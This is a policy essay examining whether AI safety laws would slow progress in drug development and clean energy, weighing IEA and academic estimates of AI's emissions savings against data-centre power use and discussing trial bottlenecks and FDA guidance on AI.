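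HyperQ is different because it reads documents. Google's sponsored article calls it "agentic AI", meaning software that carries out several steps by itself, but does not name the underlying model. It is probably a language model, since HyperQ has to interpret letters, land records and financial statements from hundreds of developers. If so, the clearest use of language models in this field is processing paperwork, and it dates from 2026.

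In its August 2025 paper, ERCOT considered giving language models a larger role. It thought they could help engineers with forecasts and risk assessments, or offer guidance during extreme weather, but were not reliable enough for critical tasks. Its reasons included cybersecurity risks, a lack of specialised training data and weak adaptation to physical laws. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the objections about training data and physical laws may already carry less weight. An operator would still want a guarantee that following a model's advice will not overload a line.

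### New materials and fusion

The search for new materials is less directly related to running the grid. In November 2023 Google DeepMind presented GNoME, a neural network for finding stable crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar panels. It estimates the energy of a proposed arrangement of atoms. If that energy is lower than that of any mixture of known compounds made from the same elements, the crystal should not break down into them. Researchers checked the promising candidates with slower quantum-mechanical calculations and used the results to train the network further.

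Merchant and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reported 2.2 million candidate structures and identified about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that the paper's neural network can recognise stable crystals, but it doesn't show how many of the rest are new in any interesting sense.

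The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were simple variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Researchers have also disputed the results of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed its data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that it had made no new materials. They argued that in many cases the laboratory had made a known compound whose atoms were less neatly ordered than predicted.

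Both sides can be right about GNoME, because stability alone doesn't make a crystal useful. A battery material also has to conduct ions, survive thousands of charges and be cheap to make, while a solar material has to absorb light well and last for decades outdoors. In 2024, a team from Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32 million candidates by computer, then made a solid electrolyte that needs less lithium than usual and tested it in the laboratory. It has not yet been shown to work in a commercial battery.

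Fusion researchers use AI to control plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine, magnets hold the plasma away from the walls, and the control system adjusts the magnets thousands of times a second. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave and colleagues (2022) trained a controller in a simulator and then ran it on a Swiss tokamak. The controller adjusted all 19 magnetic coils together, a job that normally takes several separately designed controllers, and held the plasma in a range of shapes.

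*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo et al., 2024) addresses a disturbance that can end a fusion reaction abruptly. On the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, the AI system predicted the instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the plasma to avoid it. Both results come from experiments on real machines, which are stronger evidence than simulations, and both used specialised models. But neither machine was built to generate electricity, and a power plant would have to hold its plasma steady for far longer, produce more energy than it uses and withstand years of neutron damage.

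## Do the energy savings outweigh the power that AI uses?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly 3% of the world's electricity, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035. It estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of what the world's factories, vehicles and buildings consume, if companies and governments overcome the barriers to adopting them.

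On these figures, AI could save more energy than it uses. One exajoule is about 278 TWh, so 13 exajoules is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what data centres are expected to use in 2030. But much of the saving would be fuel for vehicles and furnaces, while data centres run on electricity. A coal or gas plant typically burns two or more units of fuel to make one unit of electricity, so emissions are a fairer basis for comparison.

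### How the IEA estimated the savings

The emissions comparison that people usually cite comes from the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), which estimates that wide adoption of AI could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, three times the agency's highest projection for emissions from data centres. The report concluded that fears about AI speeding up climate change "appear overstated", and Axios put that conclusion in its headline, *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

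The agency's analysts started with uses of AI that have case studies, then calculated what would happen if those uses spread through whole sectors. They assumed that companies would overcome many of today's obstacles, such as missing data and incompatible equipment. They allowed for some limits that they thought nobody could remove in time, such as poor digital infrastructure in some countries. They left out any inventions that AI might lead to.

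The assumed energy savings in heavy industry are 2% to 6%. Light industry, such as machinery, can save a larger share, mostly by using less electricity. Road vehicles account for about two-thirds of the savings in transport, and half of that comes from trucking fleets, with 50% to 70% adoption depending on the country. In buildings, most of the savings come from better control of heating and cooling.

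Scaling up case studies is a reasonable way to find out what is possible, but it probably overstates what a typical user would save. Companies are more likely to publish results from projects that worked, and they tend to try new software first where they expect it to help most.

The IEA itself saw "no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of these uses, and its 2026 report gives some reasons. Energy companies said in a survey that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Many regulated utilities also earn a set return on what they invest in equipment, so they have a reason to prefer a new power line to software that would do the same job for less.

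### Why the comparison is uneven

The 1,400 million tonnes is the saving that is technically possible, while the data-centre figure is a forecast of emissions that will probably happen. Spencer and colleagues base the forecast on the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, and expected to invest about 75% more in 2026. Nobody has made a similar commitment to install energy-saving software in a third of the world's steelworks.

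Another mismatch is that the data-centre figures cover all computing, including video streaming, file storage and company databases, so they overstate AI's power use and emissions. Spencer and colleagues expect data centres that focus on AI to use about 465 TWh in 2030, roughly half the total. If AI also accounted for half of data-centre emissions in 2035, its share would be about 175 million tonnes.

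The IEA counts only the emissions from generating the electricity that data centres use. It leaves out emissions from their backup generators and from manufacturing chips, steel and concrete.

### How much adoption would be enough?

If data centres emit 350 million tonnes in 2035 and full adoption would save 1,400 million, the world must achieve a quarter of the potential savings to break even. The IEA made a similar calculation in 2025, using a slightly lower figure for data centres. It found that the savings would match the emissions if AI spread to about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry.

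These calculations leave out the rebound effect, the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. If the rebound cancels a fraction r of each saving, the share of the potential savings needed to break even is 0.25 ÷ (1 − r). With a rebound of 30%, that share is about 36%. With a rebound of 75%, even full adoption would only just offset the emissions.

The table shows how the answer changes with the rebound and with the emissions that AI has to offset.

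| Emissions to offset in 2035 | No rebound | 30% rebound | 50% rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 million tonnes, a rough figure for AI alone | 12.5% | 18% | 25% |
| 350 million tonnes, the IEA's main projection | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| 470 million tonnes, the IEA's high-growth case | 34% | 48% | 67% |

Looking only at 2035 also makes breaking even seem easier than it is, because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and data centres are emitting it now. They caused about 180 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, when AI's savings were still small. If their emissions rise steadily to 350 million tonnes in 2035, they would emit about 3,000 million tonnes in total from 2025 to 2035. If full adoption would raise AI's savings steadily from zero to 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, AI could save 8,400 million tonnes over the same period. Breaking even over the period would then take 36% of the potential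 savings without a rebound, or 51% with a rebound of 30%.

### How large could the rebound be?

The 30% is only an illustration. The IEA modelled a low and a high rebound, but did not try to estimate an upper limit because the effects are so uncertain. For example, self-driving cars could use over 20% less fuel through smoother driving and better routes, but they may also attract people who would otherwise take the bus. If fuel use per kilometre falls by 20%, a 25% increase in the distance driven cancels the saving.

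AI can also make fossil fuels cheaper, since oil and gas companies use it to find deposits and run their platforms. To illustrate the effect, the IEA calculated that a $10 fall in the price of a barrel of oil would add as much carbon dioxide as 20 million cars emit, though it did not predict that AI would lower the price by that much.

Demand for AI has grown faster than its energy efficiency. Spencer and colleagues report that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Yet electricity use at all data centres rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and Spencer and colleagues report a 50% rise at those focused on AI. Cheaper computing is only one cause of this growth. More people use AI, and they ask it to do harder things, such as making videos or carrying out long tasks on its own, which can take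 hundreds or thousands of times more energy than answering a short question.

The largest rebound might come from economic growth. If AI makes workers more productive, people will have more money and spend some of it on things that take energy to make or use. The IEA estimates that this could raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%, while the known uses of AI could save about 3%. The two percentages come from separate analyses, so the comparison is rough, but an increase in the upper part of that range could cancel the entire saving, even though people would be richer.

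### Larger estimates

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, two to four times the IEA's figure. They count all greenhouse gases, including methane from cattle, and look at only three sectors. Unlike the IEA, they include discoveries that AI has yet to make.

| Sector | What AI would help to do | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes |
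|---|---|---|
| Power | Get up to 20% more output from solar and wind plants | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Make substitutes tastier and, in the higher estimate, as cheap as the originals | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Increase shared travel and make electric cars cheaper | 0.5 to 0.6 |

They estimated how fast a product would spread by rating its price, appeal and availability with and without AI, then reading its market share off an S-shaped curve. Sales of many earlier technologies have followed a curve like this, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. In the highest estimate, substitutes take 27% to 50% of the market for meat and dairy by 2035, compared with 8% to 14% without AI. For that to happen, AI would have to solve problems of taste and cost within a decade, and shoppers would have to change what they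 eat.

Stern and colleagues estimate that data centres will emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes in 2035, more than the IEA expects. To break even, the world would need to achieve between 7% and 50% of the potential savings they estimate. Their conclusion holds without meat substitutes, since power and vehicles would together save 2.3 billion tonnes. It depends much more on power, because without that sector's 1.8 billion tonnes, the savings from vehicles alone would offset data-centre emissions only near the low end of the range.

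Better forecasts can't increase wind or sunlight, so most of the additional output would have to come from electricity that solar and wind plants could already produce but don't, because the grid cannot take it or equipment is out of order. For output to rise by the assumed 20%, plants must now be losing about a sixth of what they could produce. Some regions may waste that much, but it is a high figure for the whole world.

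The paper leaves out rebound effects and any use of AI that increases emissions. Other researchers also cannot easily check the numbers, because the data are not public. Systemiq, a consultancy that employs several of the paper's authors, stores the data, and researchers have to ask the corresponding author for access.

Others tend to leave out these limits when they repeat the result. *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, a press release from Stern's own Grantham Research Institute, said that the savings "would outweigh" the increase from data centres if people apply AI effectively. *Study*, a news item from NAM, the main lobby group for American manufacturers, also reported the finding. It added, as such reports seldom do, that Roberta Pierfederici, one of the researchers, wanted governments to take an active part in deciding how AI is applied and regulated. Stern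 and colleagues argue that markets alone may not produce the savings, so their paper gives little support for leaving AI unregulated.

Stern and colleagues also criticize two earlier estimates of how much AI could cut global emissions by 2030. Microsoft and the consultancy PwC had projected a cut of 1.5% to 4%, and Google and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had projected 5% to 10%. Stern and colleagues object that neither study was peer-reviewed or fully explained its methods, and that companies selling AI helped produce both.

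### What evidence companies offer

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) reports that Google's 5% to 10% figure came from a 2021 blog post by BCG, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". Google was still using the figure in April 2025, in policy proposals aimed at the European Union.

Joshi then examined 154 claims that particular uses of AI reduce emissions. The claims came from eight sources: two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, four Microsoft publications and one from Google. For each claim, Joshi recorded the kind of AI involved and the best evidence cited.

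| Best evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic research | 26% |
| Company websites and reports | 29% |
| News media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished research | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Some of the evidence was very weak. The IEA's statement that AI tools can prevent up to half of the waste of building materials traced back to the website of a company that estimates construction costs, and the website gave no data. Google's 2025 environmental report said that a tool for mapping the solar potential of rooftops would help its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times what running the tool emits. Joshi found in the footnotes that this figure counted the entire benefit of the solar panels. The tool's marginal benefit is only the part from panels that people would not have installed without it, which Google did not estimate.

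Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), the press release that announced the review, called 74% of the claims "unproven", but Joshi's count shows only that they did not cite published research. A company can measure a real saving in its own buildings without publishing a paper, and a published paper can be wrong. Joshi did not test whether the claims were true, and acknowledges that some of the examples involve real, measured cuts. The review did not examine the models behind the IEA's 1,400 million tonnes or the total in Stern and colleagues' paper, although Joshi argues that weak examples make those totals doubtful.

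Joshi also found that only four of the claims, all from a 2023 Microsoft publication, involved general-purpose generative tools such as ChatGPT. The other 150 involved what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as models that forecast wind or interpret satellite images. Joshi cites scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. David Rolnick, a researcher who helped found the non-profit Climate Change AI, said of the AI that helps the climate and the AI that uses the most energy: "We can have the former without the latter".

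The 150-to-four division is not clear-cut, because Joshi counted narrow generative systems as traditional, including chatbots trained only on climate reports. Joshi also counted as traditional 17 claims in which the type of AI was unclear but was not a general-purpose chatbot. The sources date from 2023 to 2025, so the count leaves out newer uses of language models, such as reading grid-connection applications.

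Spencer and colleagues, writing two months after Joshi, agree with much of this. They say that frontier models are the main reason data centres use more electricity, and that specialised models typically use far less, often by many orders of magnitude. But they add that ideas developed for one kind are also used in the other. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has also improved predictions of how new materials will behave. Energy companies are also beginning to use language models. Some of the savings may therefore depend on frontier research, though not necessarily on every new data centre.

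This limits how useful the break-even calculation is to a legislator. It can show whether AI as a whole might reduce emissions, but a law usually affects only part of AI. A moratorium on new data centres, for example, would reduce the savings only slightly if software for trucks and factories could run on existing machines.

### Gas plants and electricity bills

Data centres' share of emissions also varies by region, which global totals don't show. The IEA projected in 2025 that data centres would cause 3.3% of America's emissions from burning fuel by 2035, compared with about 1% worldwide and less than 0.5% in the European Union.

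Some American data centre developers are building their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Spencer and colleagues expect 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants by 2030, mostly in the United States, though only about a fifth of the projects they tracked had started clearing land or building. If all that capacity ran non-stop and emitted as little as an efficient gas plant, it would produce roughly 45 to 85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The real output would be lower, because a data centre that relies on its own plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses.

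A fuel saving in a German trucking fleet can offset carbon dioxide from a gas plant in Virginia, because carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. The saving does not reduce the other pollution that people breathe from the plant.

Data centres can also bring clean power to the grid. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Their conditional deals with developers of small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts that year, although the first reactors are unlikely to run before about 2030. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, said that AI was becoming "an energy maker" as well as "an energy taker". But this benefit comes from the companies' spending, so any other large buyer of electricity could provide it. And a new solar farm that supplies only a new data centre does not reduce the emissions from generating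 power for existing customers.

The effect on household bills is harder to predict. In PJM's region, which includes the world's best-known cluster of data centres, in Virginia, power plants are paid to promise that they will be available when demand is high. The price of those promises reached its legal maximum in the two latest auctions that Spencer and colleagues examined. PJM's independent monitor named expected demand from data centres as a key cause, but long waits to connect new plants and stricter rules for gas plants also contributed.

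From 2019 to 2024, American states where electricity use grew faster generally did not have larger price increases. Data centres use power fairly steadily, so where the grid has spare capacity, they can spread its fixed costs over more sales. State averages can still hide increases near a large cluster of data centres, where utilities need new lines and plants. Regulators decide how much of that cost the data centres pay and how much other customers pay. A family in Virginia could therefore pay more for electricity even in a year when AI reduced the world's emissions.

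## What else holds back new medicines and clean power?

A better AI model may do little for a drug that is waiting for trial volunteers or a solar farm that is waiting for a grid connection. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what AI could do for humanity, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, notes that an air force with no spare planes likewise gains little by hiring more pilots. People who argue that a safety law would delay cures or clean power assume that AI progress is the limiting factor.

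### Patients and time

Clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to IQVIA data reported by Applied Clinical Trials (2026). It lengthened by more than a year from 2024 to 2025, while AI tools were improving quickly. One year's change may be noise, and the 2025 figure only matches the 2022 figure, but there is no sign yet that AI has shortened clinical development.

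Part of the increase was idle time. The IQVIA Institute found that the gap between one trial and the next grew by three months. Enrolment also took longer, with a median of more than 16 months in 2025 (IQVIA, 2026). This was partly because cancer trials made up a larger share of the total, which pushed the median up even though they enrolled patients faster than before.

*Improving Recruitment Into Research Studies via Electronically Collected Patient-Entered Data* (2025) repeats a common estimate that recruitment problems delay or end about 80% of trials. The estimate combines trials that finish a month late with trials that close for lack of patients, so it is little help in estimating how much time is lost to recruitment.

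AI can search medical records for eligible patients, but staff still have to enrol them. *From matching to facilitation* (2026), by researchers who recruited more than 2,300 people in eight countries for a lung cancer study, reports that the consent discussion alone takes 60 to 90 minutes, in clinics where an appointment lasts 15 to 20. Coordinating samples and scans between departments takes weeks of staff time per patient. Patients face extra blood tests, travel and insurance paperwork. Software might take over some of the administration, but patients would still have to agree to the extra visits and attend them.

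After patients enrol in a trial, researchers have to wait for results. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, in a passage quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in 2026, points out that chronic diseases develop over years or decades, so outcomes such as disability, organ failure or death take a long time to measure. Ageing is the extreme case, because a trial would have to follow large numbers of people for decades.

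Instead of waiting for the outcome patients care about, researchers can sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as a blood marker that predicts that outcome. But they first have to show that the prediction holds. In January 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that validating one endpoint took 12 years, and blamed fragmented data and misaligned incentives. AI could speed up the analysis if researchers shared their data, but it can't supply data on patients nobody has followed.

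### Knowledge, money and approval

Filipova and colleagues found that most drugs that fail in trials do so for biological reasons. Cure's *What's Standing Between a Promising Drug and the Patients Who Need It?* (2026) quotes a similar estimate, about 75%, from the head of a company that sells AI simulations of trials. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the problem is clearly one of understanding disease, and more capable AI might help most there.

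AI would still need data to learn from. Sean McClain, who founded the AI drug company Absci, told a forum of US senators that biological data are scarce compared with the text and pictures on the internet, and called this shortage "the bottleneck to scaling AI in biology" (McClain, *Absci at the Senate AI Forum*, 2023). McClain has a commercial interest in this claim because Absci produces such data, but it is consistent with Shaywitz's doubts about how far laboratory results carry over.

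Money does not seem to be short overall. Biopharma funding rose in 2024 for the second year running, according to the IQVIA Institute. IQVIA (2026) reports that it stayed well above pre-pandemic levels in 2025, when development slowed. But investors avoid some fields. Teslo says the size and length of trials for drugs against ageing have been a major deterrent to investment in them.

Developing new drugs has also become more expensive. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes Eroom's law, the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled roughly every nine years since the 1950s, or about a hundredfold over 60 years. Computers became far cheaper and more powerful during the same period, so better research tools do not guarantee cheaper medicines.

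Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports Teslo's view that trial costs have driven the trend more than discovery costs, and that policy changes would probably do more to address it than technology. Sertkaya and Berger's estimates partly support this, since trials and review make up 60% of a drug's full cost, but the remaining 40% is still substantial.

Some companies with a large stake in AI accept much of this account. OpenAI notes in a policy paper that trials take nearly 7.5 years on average. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders help fund the super PAC Leading the Future, goes further in its newsletter. *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled while American approvals have stayed at around 50 a year, and concludes that discovery "has not been the primary bottleneck". Some of that gap may be only a lag, since a candidate found five years ago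 is probably still in trials.

The regulator's final decision is a smaller obstacle. On Sertkaya and Berger's figures, an instant decision would shorten the whole path by about 13%. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes Elsa, a language model that helps FDA staff write and summarise reports, and plans for AI agents to support reviews. Any time these tools save would benefit every drug under review, whether or not AI had found it.

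### Connections, equipment and skills

Studies keep new American power plants waiting, typically for more than five years. Software may speed up some of these studies, but it can't grant permits or make transformers.

The IEA found in 2026 that shortages along the energy supply chain had worsened since its report the year before. Orders for gas turbines, which matter to clean power only indirectly, rose by 70% in 2025. Wind and solar farms need transformers and power electronics, and the agency expects AI servers to strain the supply of both. The power density of AI servers increased elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the agency expects it to quadruple by 2027. Data centre developers have also flooded planning authorities with applications, and communities are resisting some of the projects. Faster growth in AI could therefore lengthen the wait for clean power, at least in the short term.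 But the IEA says the boom could also attract investment in new electricity technology if the spending continues and government support is well targeted.

The agency's suggested remedies are mostly administrative. It recommends managing connection queues better, issuing permits faster, and connecting data centres sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Governments can do all of this without AI developers releasing new models.

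Energy companies in the IEA's survey named a lack of digital skills as their largest barrier to using AI. The agency also lists fragmented data, old equipment without digital controls, and worries about privacy and cybersecurity. Open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, so in most places an outside firm with a good forecasting model may not be able to get the records it needs. Policies that promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of the world's energy demand.

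The survey is good evidence that existing AI is underused, but it concerns the adoption of AI, and a lack of digital skills is not necessarily the largest barrier to clean power itself. Better AI might also lower the skills barrier. A general-purpose model that can write and maintain software could let a utility with few programmers do more, in which case delaying such models would do some harm. But a law that made AI-assisted attacks less likely might ease utilities' worries about cybersecurity and make them more willing to connect their equipment.

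### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei makes the most ambitious case that AI is what is missing. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed.

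Such a system would act as a "virtual biologist", choosing experiments, directing robots or human staff, and inventing new methods, as well as analysing data that people had collected. Amodei estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR and the messenger RNA used in some vaccines.

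He thinks more talent could raise the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold, and gives several reasons. A few researchers make many of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. The projects behind these discoveries were often small, and most did not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

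The essay also describes limits on what intelligence can do. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and one experiment often has to finish before the next can begin. Data may be missing, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits constrain what people can do, and Amodei names nuclear power as a technology that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Nobody can get around the laws of physics. He expects AI to get around many of the other limits over time, but they make him doubt that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

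Amodei presents all this as educated guesswork, and he heads a company that sells AI. He does not use it to argue against safety measures. He thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depend much more on what people choose to do, and that those risks stand in the way of the good future he describes.

### How short could trials become?

The prediction depends heavily on how long trials take. Suppose AI leads to a discovery three years after powerful AI arrives, and researchers need another year to turn it into a drug candidate. Patients would get the drug in year five if trials and approval took one year, but in year 14 if they took ten years, as they do now. In the slower case, biology would have advanced as fast as Amodei expects, but medicine would lag well behind.

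Amodei argues that about a year is realistic. He says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a large study to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the first messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been possible.

Statistics support part of this. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A drug with twice the effect therefore needs a quarter as many people. If recruiting the larger group would have taken 16 months, recruiting the smaller one at the same rate takes 4. Following the patients for a year still takes a year, so the trial shrinks from 28 months to 16.

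However well a drug works, researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators may accept more uncertainty for a fatal disease than for a pill that healthy people would take for decades. The Covid-19 vaccines are also an unusual example, because infections were so common that researchers could count cases within months, and governments shared the cost.

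Amodei still held this view in early 2026. He suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that as AI designs better drugs, trials will speed up and "let's say, they will take one year". In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo calls this a common but flawed idea and replies that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress today. Her hardest point to answer is that some outcomes take years to appear. A drug may be very good at preventing Alzheimer's disease, but if the people taking it would not have fallen ill for 15 years, a one-year trial can show that it works only with a trusted surrogate endpoint.

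Amodei thinks AI could produce cell models, animal models or simulations that predict human responses better, so that fewer trials fail, but this is still a hope. He says that drugs against ageing especially need a faster way of testing. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable than his "geniuses" could argue that he underestimates how many limits it would overcome. For now, the endpoint that took 12 years to validate is a reason to expect such substitutes to arrive slowly.

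His timetable has moved a little. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in early 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast summarised his view as "just a few years away". He keeps the same definition of powerful AI in a later essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

### The FDA's rules for AI evidence

Drug developers who use AI already have to meet the ordinary legal standards for safety, effectiveness and manufacturing. The main document on how AI fits into those standards is the FDA's draft guidance from January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It is about credibility, meaning justified trust in a model's performance in a particular use.

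The FDA recommends seven steps. A company defines the question the model will help answer, describes exactly how it will use the model, and assesses the risk. It then writes a plan for testing the model, carries it out, records the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use. The agency illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical cases.

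| | A trial of a drug with a life-threatening side effect | A factory that fills vials |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| How the company uses the model | The model alone decides | The model checks every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch |
| Model's influence on the decision | High | Low |
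| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

Risk here depends on how the software is used, so the same software could need light checks in one setting and thorough ones in another. The FDA may ask for details of a high-risk model's design, its training data and how the company tested it, but may ask for very little about a low-risk one.

The draft does not apply to AI used in drug discovery or in office work such as drafting a submission. It would therefore not cover the models that chose rentosertib's target and designed its molecule. Henderson writes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the European Medicines Agency's framework does not exclude discovery, so European practice may differ. In January 2026 the two agencies issued ten shared, non-binding principles for using AI in drug development.

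The guidance is not binding either, and it appears to still be a draft in late 2026. Henderson reported in mid-2026 that the FDA had not finalised it, more than a year after the comment period closed. In July, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the FDA's drug centre had added to its plans a further document on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical studies. The FDA (2026), which now calls AI "super intelligence" under an executive order, said in November that advancing a regulatory framework for it was a key priority.

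Staff changes may slow that work. Marty Makary, the commissioner who promoted AI at the agency, left in 2026, as did its chief AI officer. Tala Fakhouri, formerly the drug centre's contact for the draft, told Bilodeau it was "unclear now" who was leading the agency's efforts. Industry and academic groups have also asked the FDA to clarify what it wants from a proposed pilot of AI in early trials, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

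Companies have used AI in their applications despite the lack of final rules. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. Uncertainty about what reviewers will accept could still make companies cautious, and final FDA guidance might help them more than a lighter law on frontier models.

### Would an AI law regulate drugs twice?

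McClain told the senators that an AI-designed drug goes through the same FDA process as any other, so more rules for the AI that found it "would amount to double regulating". The objection is sound when both sets of rules address the same harm. If a bad model proposes a toxic molecule, animal studies and trials are meant to catch it. A law that made Absci prove the accuracy of its design software before testing any molecule would add cost and protect few patients. The FDA has in effect taken the same view by leaving discovery out of its draft.

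But a law like SB 53 deals with harms that the FDA never examines. The FDA would not review a pathogen that someone made with AI, because the maker would not apply to sell it. A drug trial also cannot show whether the AI model used to develop the drug could help someone make a weapon. Laboratories already follow separate rules for testing medicines and for handling dangerous germs.

McClain said that policymakers should treat AI-assisted bioterrorism as a matter of "when", not "if", but he preferred partnerships between government and companies to restrictions on the tools.

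Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposed firmer measures to the Senate HELP Committee in 2023. He wanted everyone in the United States who buys synthetic DNA to use suppliers that screen orders and customers. He also wanted developers of models with serious dual-use risks to test for those risks, and a federal agency to audit the results. These measures could burden drug research, because Inglesby's concern extended to specialised tools for designing proteins and viruses. A company like Absci could fairly object to the cost or scope of such a rule, but it could not fairly argue that the FDA already covers the risk.

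Duplication is more likely with AI that makes decisions about patients. Pandolfi's 2025 article *The Hidden Healthcare Cost of AI Overreach*, which supported a pause on state AI laws, warned that broad state rules on "consequential" decisions could require bias audits and impact assessments for medical devices that the FDA already regulates. Such rules might also cover some trial software, including a model like the one in the FDA's example that decides who stays in hospital. Pandolfi noted that Colorado's law had broad exemptions for federally regulated products, while New York's proposals did not. Legislators can remove much of the overlap with a similar exemption, without weakening the duties of frontier developers.

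## Do these benefits depend on the AI systems that safety laws cover?

Nimbus found zasocitinib with simulation and machine learning built for chemistry. Insilico used its own drug-finding software for rentosertib, and Britain's grid operator forecasts solar power with a model that cannot generate text. If most proven benefits come from specialised models like these, a legislature could restrict the most general AI systems and lose little progress in medicine or clean power, as supporters of strict limits often argue. Opponents reply that general models now do scientific work themselves, and since 2025 these opponents have had real examples to cite.

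### Keeping the tools and stopping superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's dangers, published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. An accompanying note acknowledges that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", but objects to many companies' aim of building systems that far outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year.

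Some signatories come close to promising that tools could deliver the same cures as superintelligence, though the statement itself does not. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, who wants tools that cure diseases and calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, was more careful. He said that advances in frontier systems "could unlock solutions to major global challenges" and asked for a way to make such systems safe first.

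Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, gives a fuller argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay he revised in 2025. He wants society to close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, and to build powerful, trustworthy tools instead. In the chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, he argues that this would not mean giving up AI's promise, because people could still build many other kinds of AI. The institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* lists the conditions he would attach to them, including human control, legal liability and limits on access.

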